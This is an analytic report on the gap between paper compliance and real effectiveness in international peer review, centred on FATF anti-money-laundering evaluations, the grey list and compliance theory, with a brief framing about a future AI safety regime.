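# Paper Compliance and Real Effectiveness in International Peer Review, with Lessons for an AI Safety Regime

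## How countries review each other, and how a good record can hide a weak system

Countries that join an international agreement against corruption, money laundering or the spread of nuclear weapons commit to adopting certain rules and making them work. Adopting the rules is much easier than making them work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, has measured the difference for rules meant to keep public officials honest. In its *Anti-Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026), member countries average 63% on the strength of their integrity regulations and 44% on implementing them, a gap of 19 percentage points. The gap is 26 points in the 25 non-member "partner" countries that the OECD also scored.

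The OECD takes a list of standard regulations and subtracts the share a country carries out in practice from the share it has in place. In the 2024 edition, the same calculation gave a gap of 17 points for member countries, so the gap does not seem to be closing. Most countries, for example, have conflict-of-interest policies for judges and prosecutors, but judges and prosecutors consistently submit the required declarations of interests in fewer than a third of OECD members. Only about one member in four tracks whether it is carrying out its own anti-corruption strategy. Among partner countries it is one in two, but their gap is wider, so tracking doesn't seem to be enough by itself.

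In this report, paper compliance means having the required laws, institutions and declarations, whether or not they achieve their purpose. Effectiveness means how far a country's system achieves the standard's purpose. The OECD's 44% falls between the two. A country where every judge files a declaration has gone beyond paper compliance, but its judges may still take bribes.

The question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI) because companies and governments have begun to adopt safety rules for the most capable models, and several proposals would set up an international body to check on them. Such a body could certify documents without reducing the risks, as older regimes sometimes have.

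### How a peer review runs

Most of those older regimes rely on peer review, in which officials from member countries assess another member against agreed standards, usually with help from the permanent staff (the secretariat) of an international organisation. Carraro and Jongen (2020), in *Background paper on peer review in financial integrity matters*, call it the most common monitoring tool in financial integrity, a field that covers corruption, tax and money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, runs an especially thorough version called mutual evaluation, which is the easiest to follow from start to finish. The timings below come from the October 2024 text of its procedures, which FATF amended again in June 2026.

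A review starts from a standard. FATF's has 40 Recommendations about laws and powers, and 11 results, called Immediate Outcomes, that a working system should produce. Countries are rated on each set separately. FATF picks a team of five or six experts, mostly officials from other member governments, including at least one lawyer, one financial specialist and one person from law enforcement. The country under review has no say in the choice.

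The country then assesses itself. Seven months before the visit, it answers a questionnaire about any laws it has changed, and about four months before the visit, it sends evidence of results, such as statistics and case studies. According to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, a government counts as compliant only if it can prove to the other members that it is. The assessors check the laws at their desks and write a scoping note, which marks out areas for more or less attention. They make the final decision on the note, but under FATF's procedures they should agree it with the country as far as they can.

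The visit lasts around 13 to 16 working days, with nine or ten spent in meetings. It focuses mainly on effectiveness, since the team has mostly reviewed the laws already. The country drafts the programme with the secretariat. Assessors can ask for extra meetings, and they can meet banks and other private bodies without an official present if they think the official would make people less frank.

At least 29 weeks then pass before the plenary, the meeting of member countries that debates and adopts the report. During that time the country comments on two drafts and meets the assessors face to face. Three outside reviewers also comment, but they have no power to change anything. The organisers narrow the open disagreements to between five and seven beforehand, and the plenary discusses them for three or four hours. It can overrule a draft rating only if every member except the assessed country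 agrees. This protects assessors from a country with a few allies, but it also makes an overly generous rating hard to lower.

FATF usually publishes a report about two months after its plenary adopts it, following a further quality check by its wider network of countries. FATF (2026) said in June that its plenary had adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye and that it would publish them in September or October.

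The last step is follow-up. Under the rules for the current round, which FATF (2022) published before the round began, a country has three years to deal with the problems on its list and faces a range of measures if it fails. Evaluations take place every six years, and the amount of monitoring in between depends on how well the country did. A country that did well reports on itself after three years. FATF circulates the report to the other members, but nobody analyses what it says about effectiveness. If the same country wants a better rating for its laws, experts examine the claim. The worst performers get much closer monitoring and may be put on a public list.

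### Who inspects, and who decides

Other organisations carry out these steps differently. Carraro and Jongen compare FATF with two reviews that the OECD hosts, the Working Group on Bribery (on companies that bribe foreign officials) and the Global Forum (on whether tax authorities share information). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides a contrast to peer review. Its international secretariat carries out safeguards, which are inspections and accounting checks to verify that nuclear material is not going into weapons.

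| | Who inspects | What they may see | Who decides | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | Five or six experts, mostly from other governments | The country's submissions, two weeks of meetings, private talks with banks | The plenary; only full agreement among the other members overrules the assessors | Closer follow-up and, for serious weaknesses, public listing |
| OECD Working Group on Bribery | Experts from two member countries, with the secretariat | Questionnaire answers, a country visit, talks with business and civil society | All members except the reviewed country, by consensus | A critical public report, extra reporting, sometimes a repeat review |
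| OECD Global Forum | Two expert assessors; the secretariat drafts the report | Questionnaire answers, comments from other members, usually a visit | A group of members, in which no single country can block | A public rating on a four-step scale, yearly reports until the country has dealt with the recommendations |
| IAEA | Inspectors whom the agency employs | Nuclear material and sites that the state has declared; more where it has accepted the voluntary Additional Protocol | A Board of Governors of 35 countries, by vote if necessary | A report to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions |

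IAEA inspectors can weigh material, take samples and seal doors, while FATF and OECD assessors have to judge a whole system of courts, police and banks largely from what people tell them and from government figures. Physical evidence gives the IAEA a real advantage, but only at the places its inspectors can reach, as Iraq showed before 1991. In all four cases, governments rather than inspectors or assessors decide what a finding means and what to do about it.

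The review attached to the United Nations Convention against Corruption is far weaker than any of these. It gives the reviewed state a say over its own report. Only the executive summary has to be published, and in 2020 a little over half of states allowed publication of the full text. There was no systematic follow-up. Ninety per cent of states had reported legal reforms to comply with the convention, but Carraro and Jongen point out that the states supplied this information themselves and that it is hard to verify what the review contributed.

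### Five reasons a good record can mislead

When the laws are in place but the harm continues, at least five things may have gone wrong. To tell them apart, suppose a treaty meant to stop ferries from sinking requires every country to limit passenger numbers and inspect its boats.

- Rules adopted for show: the government passes a ferry act to please its lenders and tells the harbour police to ignore it.
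- Too little capacity: the ministry means every word of the act and has two inspectors for four hundred ferries.
- Faithful practice of rules that do not work: inspectors count every passenger, and the boats go down because of the cargo.
- Reviewers who cannot see the failure: foreign experts tour the main port and never reach the river landings where the overloaded boats leave.
- Measurement that rewards what is easy to show: the review scores the number of inspections, so inspectors visit the newest ferry thirty times.

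All five countries might get the same respectable report, even though they need quite different treatment. Threats may move a government that is pretending to comply, but a ministry with two inspectors will probably respond to a threat by producing more paperwork, because it lacks the capacity to do much else. This kind of weakness is common. By its tenth anniversary, the UN corruption review had identified close to 4,000 needs for technical assistance across 108 countries.

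International whaling is the best-known case of a rule that countries followed but that failed. Members of the international whaling convention stayed within the catch quotas their commission set, and the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high. Even the strictest inspection of the fleets' compliance would not have caught the problem.

Reviewers see too little partly because of how the reviews are designed. The OECD-hosted reviews of rules against corporate profit-shifting involve no country visits, which is one reason they can take place so often. FATF's assessors do travel, but they have around ten days of meetings to assess an entire financial system, and the country helps write the programme. Under the procedures that FATF (2022) circulated ahead of the current round, the country may also redact documents "if necessary" before handing them over. Each of these arrangements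 has decent reasons behind it (police files contain names, and nobody can inspect every bank), but each also means that reviewers may miss something.

A law is easier to grade than a result. A reviewer can compare it with the standard, and two reviewers will mostly agree. Whether less dirty money moves through a country's banks is a matter of judgement, and the country will argue about it. A government with limited time before a review therefore has good reason to start with its laws, even if it sincerely wants to reduce money laundering.

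### What does high compliance prove?

Scholars of international law had a version of this argument in the 1990s, about treaties in general. Two American lawyers, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, opened it with *On Compliance* (1993). They concede that nobody can establish by counting whether states usually keep their treaties or break them whenever it suits them, so either view is a background assumption. They prefer to assume that states tend to comply, for three reasons. First, reassessing every time whether a treaty still serves their interests takes states a lot of work, and bureaucracies follow existing rules by habit. Second, states negotiate treaties to fit their interests in the first place. Third, officials feel bound by law, as suggested by the years they spend negotiating the wording.

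If that is right, most failures to comply have causes other than calculated cheating, and Chayes and Chayes describe three. Treaty language is often ambiguous, sometimes on purpose, because the negotiators could not agree. Some states lack the capacity to do what they promised. The social and economic changes that a treaty calls for also take time, so an early assessment will show a shortfall. Chayes and Chayes accept that some violations are deliberate, as when governments sign human rights agreements to appease an audience and have little intention of carrying them out, but they regard such cases as infrequent. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use, and think a regime does better to clarify its rules, help the states that struggle and make everyone's conduct visible.

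Three years later, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They accept that compliance is generally good and that there has been little enforcement, but dispute that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to rehearsal time have hurt the local orchestra. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district without cuts, counts few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks that the under-rehearsed orchestra may have switched to easier music. States similarly tend to avoid treaties they expect to break.

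So a compliance rate means little until one knows how hard the piece was. Downs and colleagues call this the depth of cooperation: how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They use a model of two countries cutting tariffs to show why depth and enforcement should go together. Each country gains if both cut, and gains more for a while if it cheats. The other can answer by going back to high tariffs for some number of periods, T. Cheating does not pay as long as

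gain from cheating once ≤ L × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

where L is what the cheat loses in each period without cooperation, and δ, which is 0.95 in their example, discounts losses that lie further off. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation on the left grows faster than L does, so the punishment has to last longer. Starting from tariffs of 100%, a 5% reduction needs a punishment of two periods. Even permanent retaliation cannot hold together a reduction of more than about 37%. These figures depend on payoffs that the authors assumed, and only the general shape should carry any weight.

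Downs and colleagues draw their evidence from arms control, the environment and trade. The 1979 SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70%, which was close to what both sides were planning. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol. In world trade, where commitments did become more demanding, enforcement grew with them. Members of the old trade agreement, the GATT, authorised retaliation only once, while its successor, the World Trade Organization, makes authorisation almost automatic. Downs and colleagues also cite the naval limits of the 1920s, which did constrain countries. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian one each came out 20% bigger than announced, which is hard to attribute to unclear drafting.

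The argument has weaknesses, some of which the authors concede. The nuclear and conventional arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with no provision for enforcement. The authors answer that the Soviet system was collapsing anyway, which is plausible but convenient. Their theory also depends on states being tempted to cheat in many areas, which they say is hard to establish directly.

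The narrower point about evidence seems right, and it carries over to peer review. A high average rating may mean that members have worked hard, or that the standard required little beyond what they already had. Carraro and Jongen similarly warn about comparing one review with another, since reviews that look only at laws tend to report better numbers than those that look at enforcement. Chayes and Chayes may still be right about why states fall short. A country with a poor rating may well be short of staff, so it would be a mistake to infer bad faith from the score.

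Neither side says much about results. Chayes and Chayes mention the whales in a footnote and then treat compliance as a reasonable first approximation to effectiveness. Downs and colleagues measure depth by what the treaty requires, so a demanding but useless treaty would count as deep.

The sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), distinguish two kinds of decoupling in organisations. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a rule but does not follow it. In means–ends decoupling, it follows the rule but does not achieve the intended result. Mock compliance is a deliberate form of policy–practice decoupling, in which a government adopts rules for show, with no intention of applying them. The political economist Andrew Walter used the term in *Governing Finance* (2008), a study of East Asian governments adopting international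 financial standards after the crisis of 1997–98. He expected mock compliance mainly where real compliance would be expensive for local firms and outsiders would find it difficult to tell the difference.

Carraro and Jongen recommend reviewing practice as well as statutes because this makes mock compliance harder. But Bromley and Powell expect that as outside scrutiny grows, organisations will do more of what the rules prescribe and means–ends decoupling will become more common. This is when organisations follow rules that don't achieve their purpose. If they are right, stricter reviews would make ferry operators count every passenger, but boats would still leave with too much cargo.

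## Money laundering rules: one rating for laws, another for results

Money laundering means disguising where criminal money came from so that its owner can spend it. The rules against it rely mostly on banks, lawyers and estate agents to check who their customers are and report suspicious payments, on supervisors to make sure that they do, and on police and prosecutors to act on the information. A government can write these duties into law in a year or two, but getting estate agents to ask where a buyer's money came from usually takes longer.

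Before 2013, FATF gave each country one set of ratings. Assessors were supposed to consider effectiveness when they rated a country on a Recommendation, but they folded it into the same grade as the law. A reader who saw a middling grade couldn't tell whether the country had a weak statute or a good statute that nobody used. The methodology that FATF adopted in 2013 rates the two separately. In a handout on its evaluations, FATF says that most countries now have the rules they need, which it credits to its own work, and that they have to use those rules to get results.

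Assessors now rate a country's technical compliance with each Recommendation as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. They rate its effectiveness on each Immediate Outcome as high, substantial, moderate or low. FATF groups the top two grades on each scale in its statistics, and "adequate" below means either of those grades.

### How assessors reach a rating

Immediate Outcome 5, for example, concerns anonymous companies. A company can own a house or a bank account without its paperwork naming its beneficial owner, the person who really controls it. A country achieves this outcome if criminals cannot misuse its companies and trusts and the authorities can identify their beneficial owners without obstacles.

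No visiting team can observe that directly. FATF (2022), in the methodology that assessors now use, therefore breaks each outcome into "core issues", which are questions that every team has to answer. For company ownership, the main ones are roughly these:

- How well do the authorities understand the ways in which criminals could misuse companies and trusts?
- What has the country done to prevent it?
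- How quickly can the police and other authorities get accurate, up-to-date information about owners?
- Do people who fail to provide that information face penalties that would deter them?

The methodology also lists evidence that might help, such as criminal cases involving shell companies, penalties authorities have imposed, and investigators' experience of trying to trace an owner. Assessors weigh the answers in light of the country's risks and decide how far it achieves the outcome overall, with no formula for turning the answers into a grade. "High" means the country achieves the outcome to a very large extent, with minor improvements needed. "Substantial" means to a large extent, with moderate improvements needed, and "moderate" means to some extent, with major improvements needed. "Low" means to a negligible extent or not at all.

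The most recent large example is the United States. A team visited in March 2026, and FATF (2026) published its evaluation on 1 December. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), an opinion piece by a writer on offshore finance, quotes the findings on company ownership at some length.

The assessors found large gaps in the federal reporting system meant to prevent misuse. It did not cover companies formed in the United States. Foreign companies had to report, but they could leave out American owners, and nobody checked what they submitted. The assessors estimated that 11,667 foreign companies a year would have to report, compared with the 32 million companies the system was originally meant to cover. State company registries generally don't collect the names of beneficial owners either.

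The evidence on access to information was more mixed. American investigators can identify owners in complex cases, but the information is scattered and slow to obtain. The assessors thought this made it hard to search systematically for companies involved in fraud, drug trafficking or sanctions evasion. The US also "did not demonstrate" that the narrower system was proportionate to its risks, which counted against it because the burden of proof is on the country being assessed.

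The assessors rated the outcome low, which seems reasonable but involved judgement. A country whose investigators can trace owners in its hardest cases might argue that it achieves the outcome "to some extent", which would mean a moderate rating. Every effectiveness rating has a boundary like this, and governments have good reason to argue about which side they fall on.

### 76% for laws, and much less for results

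By the end of 2021, FATF and its regional partner bodies had evaluated 120 of 205 jurisdictions under the 2013 methodology. The *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (FATF, 2022) combined the ratings and put satisfactory implementation of the 40 Recommendations at 76%, up from 36% in 2012.

The picture for results was much worse:

- 52% of jurisdictions had adequate laws on company ownership, but only 9% were effective at making ownership transparent.
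- Only 10% had effective supervision of banks and other businesses with duties under the rules.
- 97% had low or moderate ratings for prevention by private firms, which covers things like checking customers and reporting suspicious transactions.

FATF also found that investigations and prosecutions were rare in most countries, especially in complex or cross-border cases, and that authorities recovered a tiny fraction of criminal proceeds. It complained that many countries still took a "tick box" approach, passing laws without attending to results. One explanation it gave for poor ratings on understanding risk was that many governments had only just assessed their risks and hadn't had time to act on them. Capacity probably matters too. Over 80% of FATF's members, which are mostly large economies, had adequate ratings for understanding and responding to their risks, compared with 19% of countries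 that belong only to a regional body.

These figures are the best-known evidence that countries adopt money laundering rules without making them work. They need some care, though, for three reasons.

The most serious problem is that FATF measured laws and effectiveness at different times. It updated the ratings for laws from later follow-up reports where it could, but took the ratings for effectiveness from each country's original evaluation. If a country was rated poorly on both in 2015, passed a good law in 2017, and its police began using that law well in 2018, the 2022 study would include the improvement in the law but not in policing. Part of the gap between 52% and 9% must come from this difference in timing. The problem is smaller for the 10% and 97% figures, which don't involve a comparison with laws, but some of those ratings were also years old when FATF published the study.

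The rise from 36% to 76% has a different weakness, because the grading method changed between the two figures. The 2012 figure probably comes from the previous round, in which a country could lose marks for failing to apply a law. From 2013 that failure counted under effectiveness instead, so a country could improve its score for laws without doing anything. FATF says the rise demonstrates the positive impact of its evaluations. They may well have pushed countries to legislate, but the change in grading could account for some of the rise.

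The two scales also have different cut-offs. A "largely compliant" rating allows only minor shortcomings, while a "substantial" rating for effectiveness allows moderate ones, which should make effectiveness easier to pass. But each Immediate Outcome depends on several laws and agencies, and one serious failure can lower the whole rating. The gap of 43 percentage points is therefore large but hard to interpret.

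### What the follow-up rules reward

FATF's follow-up rules cause the timing problem, which affects governments' incentives as well as the statistics. A country can get a better rating for a new law between evaluations, but it gets no credit for training prosecutors or visiting more estate agents until the next evaluation. In the previous round that wait averaged ten years, longer than most finance ministers stay in office. A minister who wants credit for her work therefore has more reason to send a bill to parliament than to improve enforcement.

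In 2016, FATF rated the United States' company ownership law non-compliant and its effectiveness in the same area low. Congress then passed the Corporate Transparency Act, and companies had to start reporting their owners to the US Treasury on 1 January 2024. Less than three months later, FATF raised the law's rating two grades, from non-compliant to largely compliant, according to its *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024). This was the country's seventh follow-up report with new ratings for laws. FATF's *United States* page listed the 2024 ratings for laws alongside effectiveness ratings from 2016, including the "low" for company ownership.

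By March 2025, the Treasury had received about 15 million reports from American companies. It then exempted those companies from reporting by an interim rule, which it made final in August 2026, and it plans to delete the information they had already supplied about US persons. FATF did not lower its rating for the law to partially compliant until the December 2026 evaluation. So for about twenty months the US held a good rating for a law that no longer applied to American companies, and the "low" from 2016, though nearly a decade old, was the better guide.

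The US didn't necessarily set out to fool anyone, since it had a real reporting system for over a year before a later administration dismantled it. But a review that gives quick credit for legislation will tend to reward a new system before anyone knows whether it works or will last.

### The new round

FATF revised its methodology in 2022 in ways that addressed several of these problems, and the first evaluations under the new methodology appeared in December 2025. According to its handout, FATF shortened the time between evaluations and told assessors to put more weight on effectiveness and on a country's major risks. It wants to stop countries from concentrating on lower-risk areas "where it is comparatively easier" to investigate and convict. Previously, a country with a serious corruption problem could have won a respectable number of convictions by prosecuting people who carried small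 amounts of drug money.

Assessors also rate the financial sector separately from lawyers, accountants, estate agents and other non-financial businesses. Their recommendations come with specific actions and deadlines. FATF said in June 2026 that each country gets a roadmap for making its system more effective within three years. This is probably the change that helps most with the incentive problem, because it gives governments something to work on between evaluations besides new laws.

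The new round also allows a fairer comparison, because each report uses the same visit to rate both laws and results, and the ratings below include no later upgrades. FATF (2026) published a table of the first seven countries on 26 May, and three more reports bring the total to ten. The ratings for Canada come from FATF's *Canada* page, those for Türkiye from Hürriyet Daily News' *Ministry rules out gray-list risk after FATF review*, and those for the United States from Pycraft.

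| Country | Adequate ratings for laws (of 40) | Adequate ratings for results (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 39 | 3 |
| Belgium | 33 | 2 |
| Italy | 36 | 8 |
| Latvia | 39 | 10 |
| Malaysia | 40 | 6 |
| Serbia | 36 | 7 |
| Singapore | 38 | 7 |
| *First seven* | *261 of 280 (93%)* | *43 of 77 (56%)* |
| Canada | 36 | 6 |
| Türkiye | 38 | 3 |
| United States | 30 | 9 |
| *All ten* | *365 of 400 (91%)* | *61 of 110 (55%)* |

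The gap remains when both ratings have the same date, so the 2022 study's method cannot explain all of it. Most of the inadequate ratings for results are moderate, and the only two low ratings are both for the United States.

These ten countries are not a representative sample. Eight are members of FATF, and members did much better than other countries in at least some areas in the previous round. FATF also gives priority to countries with outdated assessments, higher risks or important financial sectors. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* page points out that the new evaluations test laws against updated standards, so these numbers don't show that the world has improved since 2022.

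Among these ten countries, the score for laws barely predicts the score for results. Austria, Latvia, Malaysia, Singapore and Türkiye all have between 38 and 40 adequate ratings for laws, but their scores for results range from 3 to 10. The United States has the lowest score for laws and the second-highest for results. The correlation between the two scores is about −0.1, which with so few countries means there is no visible relationship. Most of these countries have nearly full marks on laws, so their scores vary too little to predict much. The relationship might be quite different among poorer countries that still lack the basic statutes.

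A country's results can also be better than its laws, as the American ratings show. US law still doesn't impose the full set of money laundering duties on lawyers, accountants and estate agents, which lowers the country's ratings on several Recommendations. But the US has capable investigators and strong bank supervision, and it confiscates criminal assets, so it does well in many areas where the assessors look at practice.

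FATF now rates banks and other businesses separately. Six of the first seven countries have adequate ratings for supervision and prevention in the financial sector, but only Singapore has them for the non-financial sector. Under the old methodology, one rating for supervision and another for prevention each covered both sectors, so poor supervision of estate agents could hide decent supervision of banks. Some of the apparent improvement since the 2022 study, which found that only 10% of countries had effective supervision, may therefore come from the change in how FATF rates countries.

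The 2022 study found a very large gap between laws and results on company ownership, but the new reports show hardly any. Four of the first seven countries have adequate laws on the ownership of companies, and three (Austria, Latvia and Serbia) have adequate results. Canada and the United States have neither. A stricter standard for laws probably explains part of the change. In 2022, FATF began to require a register of owners or something equivalent, so a country can no longer score well with a statute that merely says information should be available. A stricter standard for laws can bring the two ratings closer together without any change in results.

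### Between the draft and the published report

Ratings can also change during the comments and debate before publication. Outsiders don't normally see these changes, but a leak in February 2026 made it possible to compare three countries.

ACAMS moneylaundering.com, a trade news service, obtained correspondence from before that month's plenary and reported the draft ratings in *FATF Gray-lists Kuwait, Papua New Guinea* (2026). FATF published the final ratings in April and May.

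| Country | Draft | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 2 low, 6 moderate, 2 substantial, 1 high | 8 moderate, 2 substantial, 1 high |
| Singapore | 1 low, 6 moderate, 4 substantial | 4 moderate, 7 substantial |
| Italy | 3 moderate, 8 substantial | 3 moderate, 8 substantial |

Austria received two low ratings, one because its non-financial businesses generally did not check clients and report suspicions well enough, and the other because its authorities did not pursue enough money launderers. Both ratings are moderate in the published report. Singapore's low rating, for company ownership, also became moderate, and its number of substantial ratings rose from four to seven, so at least four of its 11 ratings must have gone up. Italy's totals stayed the same, although some individual ratings could have risen while others fell.

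In total, at least six of the 33 ratings went up, and there is no sign that any went down. One obvious explanation is that governments bargained for better grades. The assessors' own governments will be reviewed too, and a delegation that makes enemies in the plenary may regret it later. The country under review also cares far more about its grade than anyone else in the plenary does. It has particular reason to contest low ratings because too many can help put it on FATF's grey list, the public list of countries under increased monitoring.

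There are innocent explanations too, and the comparison of two documents can't rule them out:

- Austria and Singapore may have supplied new evidence. A file of prosecutions that arrives late can justifiably turn a low rating into a moderate one.
- The assessors may have made mistakes. A team with two weeks in a country will misunderstand some things, and the comment period exists partly to catch them.
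- Reviewers may have found that the draft was harsher than reports on similar countries, and asked for consistency.
- The leaked ratings may have come from an early stage, when the assessors were still making up their minds.

Corrections would also tend to raise ratings even if no one acted improperly. A government will complain about a rating that is unfairly low but not about one that is unfairly high. The other members and the outside reviewers could argue for a lower rating, but they know much less about the country and have less reason to bother. So a fair process for correcting errors could still inflate ratings, because it would correct ratings that are too low more often than ratings that are too high.

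ACAMS did not establish whether FATF changed the ratings in response to discussions at the plenary, and FATF's president at the time, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, declined to discuss the findings. Three countries are too few to show whether bargaining affected the ratings. Outsiders could judge this more easily if FATF published its draft ratings with a short explanation of each change. The suspicion of bargaining would be weaker if the changes mostly cited new evidence, and stronger if influential countries gained more from the process than small ones did.

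### Do the ratings measure crime?

Some critics think that even if every rating were honest, current and free of bargaining, the ratings would not show whether the rules reduce crime.

In *Anti-money laundering effectiveness: assessing outcomes or ticking boxes?* (2018), Ronald Pol, a researcher on money laundering policy, welcomes judging countries by outcomes but argues that most of FATF's outcomes are relabelled activities and outputs. FATF's own definitions largely support him. They describe supervisors supervising, investigators using financial intelligence, prosecutors bringing cases and courts confiscating assets. Only three of the 11 outcomes (on companies, terrorist funds and weapons programmes) are about preventing wrongdoers from doing something. Even for those three, the evidence tends to be about official activity. The assessors who rated the United States on company ownership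 looked at who has to report and how fast investigators can get the information. They did not estimate how much dirty money moves through American shell companies, and it's hard to see how they could have.

In a later paper, *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Pol tried to estimate the rules' effect on crime. He concluded that they have less than a 0.1% impact on criminal finances, and that complying with them costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover from criminals. These figures are shaky because they depend on estimates of global criminal income, which are little better than guesses. They also focus on money that authorities seize, whereas the rules might do most of their good by making crime less profitable or by deterring people from it. Still, someone who thinks the deterrent effect is large should be able to offer evidence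 for it, and there isn't much.

Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday (2018) are more cautious in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* ("AML" stands for anti-money laundering). They argue that there has been very little evaluation in the social-science sense of trying to find out how well a policy achieves its goals. Nobody has a credible measure of how much laundering takes place, so nobody can tell whether it has fallen. FATF's reports contain statistics, but assessors seldom use them in a way that would answer that question.

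Results are hard to rate because the available numbers are ambiguous. If a country doubles its money laundering convictions, it may have better prosecutors or more launderers. A country with few convictions may have little crime, or police who aren't looking for it. Counts of suspicious transaction reports are ambiguous too, and a bank can inflate them by reporting almost everything to protect itself. Assessors try to interpret these figures in light of the country's risks, but they have to get much of their information about those risks from the government they are assessing.

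This makes it hard to detect the means–ends decoupling that Bromley and Powell described. FATF's effectiveness ratings are fairly good at identifying countries that pass a law and ignore it, but much less useful for identifying rules that everyone follows and that don't reduce laundering, because assessors assume that supervision, reporting and prosecution reduce it. If that assumption is wrong, a country could get 11 high ratings and have as much dirty money as before. Some rules can be tested more directly. For example, researchers have posed as customers and tried to buy anonymous companies, which at least tests whether a rule stops what it prohibits.

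A separate criticism, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank that works on security and financial crime, is that FATF relies on part-time assessors. An official on loan from another government brings recent practical experience, which is valuable because an effective system is so hard to define. But a prosecutor who takes part in only one evaluation has no others to compare it with, and the ratings depend on assessors being able to tell "to some extent" from "to a large extent". The IAEA, by contrast, employs professional inspectors.

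FATF answers some of these criticisms. It says its methodology gives assessors a common structure, which helps keep their judgements consistent. Drafts also go through several layers of review before publication. The 2022 changes respond to the complaint about easy statistics by directing attention to the biggest risks. De Anda Madrazo told reporters in February 2026 that FATF looks beyond laws on paper to how well governments imprison criminals and take away their illicit assets.

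Her examples are better evidence than a count of statutes, but Pol would presumably say that imprisonment and confiscation are still activities rather than results. The 2022 study ended with a promise to keep evaluating how FATF assesses countries and to change the methodology if necessary. Until someone finds a usable measure of laundering itself, a "substantial" rating is best read as the opinion of experienced officials from other countries that the system was working reasonably well when they visited. Governments tend to claim more than that. Türkiye's finance ministry took a report with three adequate results out of 11 as confirmation that the country had no strategic deficiencies. In November 2026 the US Treasury announced that FATF had recognised the effectiveness of the American system, but the report that appeared a few weeks later described "material deficiencies" in that system.

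## The money laundering grey list: what countries change under threat

A bad evaluation worries governments partly because it can put their country on FATF's grey list. FATF publishes the list three times a year, with a description of what each country on it has promised to fix. It can't fine countries, and it doesn't ask anyone to penalise those on the list. Many governments still work hard to stay off it, so the list is a useful test of what a threat can achieve when the body making it has no penalties of its own.

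FATF also keeps a shorter black list, which currently contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF does ask for extra checks on business with Myanmar and for financial countermeasures against Iran and North Korea.

### Getting on the list, and getting off it

Under the October 2024 text of FATF's procedures, the plenary refers a country for possible listing if its evaluation meets any one of four conditions:

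- At least 15 of its 40 ratings for laws are non-compliant or partially compliant. (The older threshold, which the Institute for Financial Integrity's *Understanding the FATF* (2026) still gives, was 20.)
- At least three of those weak ratings are for six core Recommendations, which cover basics such as making money laundering a crime and checking who customers are.
- At least nine of its 11 ratings for results are low or moderate, and at least two are low.
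- At least six of its ratings for results are low.

Under the third condition, the difference between a low and a moderate rating matters a great deal to governments. Austria's leaked draft was one moderate rating short of a referral, but its published report has no low ratings and is far from the threshold. Belgium has nine moderate ratings and avoids referral under this condition only because it has no low ones.

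A member government can also nominate a country if it has direct knowledge of serious problems, for example that the country has badly weakened its laws since its evaluation.

A referred country first gets an observation period, usually 12 months, to deal with the main problems. If a group of officials from other governments agrees that the country has largely done so, it leaves the process without being listed. Otherwise the group draws up an action plan with deadlines, and FATF asks the government for a high-level commitment to it. FATF publishes the country's name once the plenary adopts the plan.

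FATF reported concerns about Kuwait's effectiveness in June 2024 (Financial Institutions News, 2024) but did not add Kuwait to the grey list until February 2026, together with Papua New Guinea (FATF, 2026). *FATF Gray-lists Kuwait, Papua New Guinea* reported that both countries have to supervise high-risk businesses better, improve the reporting of suspicious transactions and get more accurate information about who owns companies. Both chose to defer their progress reports in June, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026).

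To get off the list, a country must complete its plan and then pass a visit. At least five members of the monitoring team meet officials, private firms and a minister, normally over two days. They must establish that the reforms are in place, that the country is sustaining them and that the government intends to continue. An ordinary evaluation visit takes about three weeks. Two days is probably enough to confirm that a country has done what it said it did, but not to find problems the plan left out.

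Monaco is a recent example. FATF listed it in June 2024 and gave its reforms a preliminary pass two years later, subject to a visit (Tanti, 2026, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*). It came off the list on 30 October 2026, along with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In June 2026, FATF had added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq and removed Algeria and Namibia. The list now has 18 countries and territories, including Vietnam, which may face stronger action. *International cooperation*, a page by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, reports that FATF expressed "significant concern" about Vietnam's pace and will consider next steps if it does not make tangible improvements by the next plenary.

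Under FATF's procedures, a country that leaves the grey list has made "significant progress" but may still have a long way to go. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026), the Reuters report on the October removals, called them a "clean bill of health", which overstates what removal means.

### How a public list becomes a cost

Banks and investors impose the penalty. After each plenary, national authorities tell their banks about the new lists. In October 2026 the US Treasury's financial crime bureau told American institutions to consider FATF's stance when reviewing their risk policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The bureau didn't tell them to stop doing business with anyone, but a bank that ignores such a notice and later handles dirty money will have to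 explain why it ignored it.

The most exposed relationships are those between correspondent banks and the foreign banks that hold accounts with them to make payments abroad. A small country's banks may depend on a handful of correspondents in New York or London. If extra checks cost more than the business earns, the correspondent may close the account. The Institute for Financial Integrity, a training company, says that banks now build FATF's evaluations into their risk scores, and that customers in countries with poor results may face extra checks or be rejected. Local firms then lobby their government to improve its performance, "or at least to improve its standing with the FATF". A government under that pressure may not care much whether it improves its performance or only its standing.

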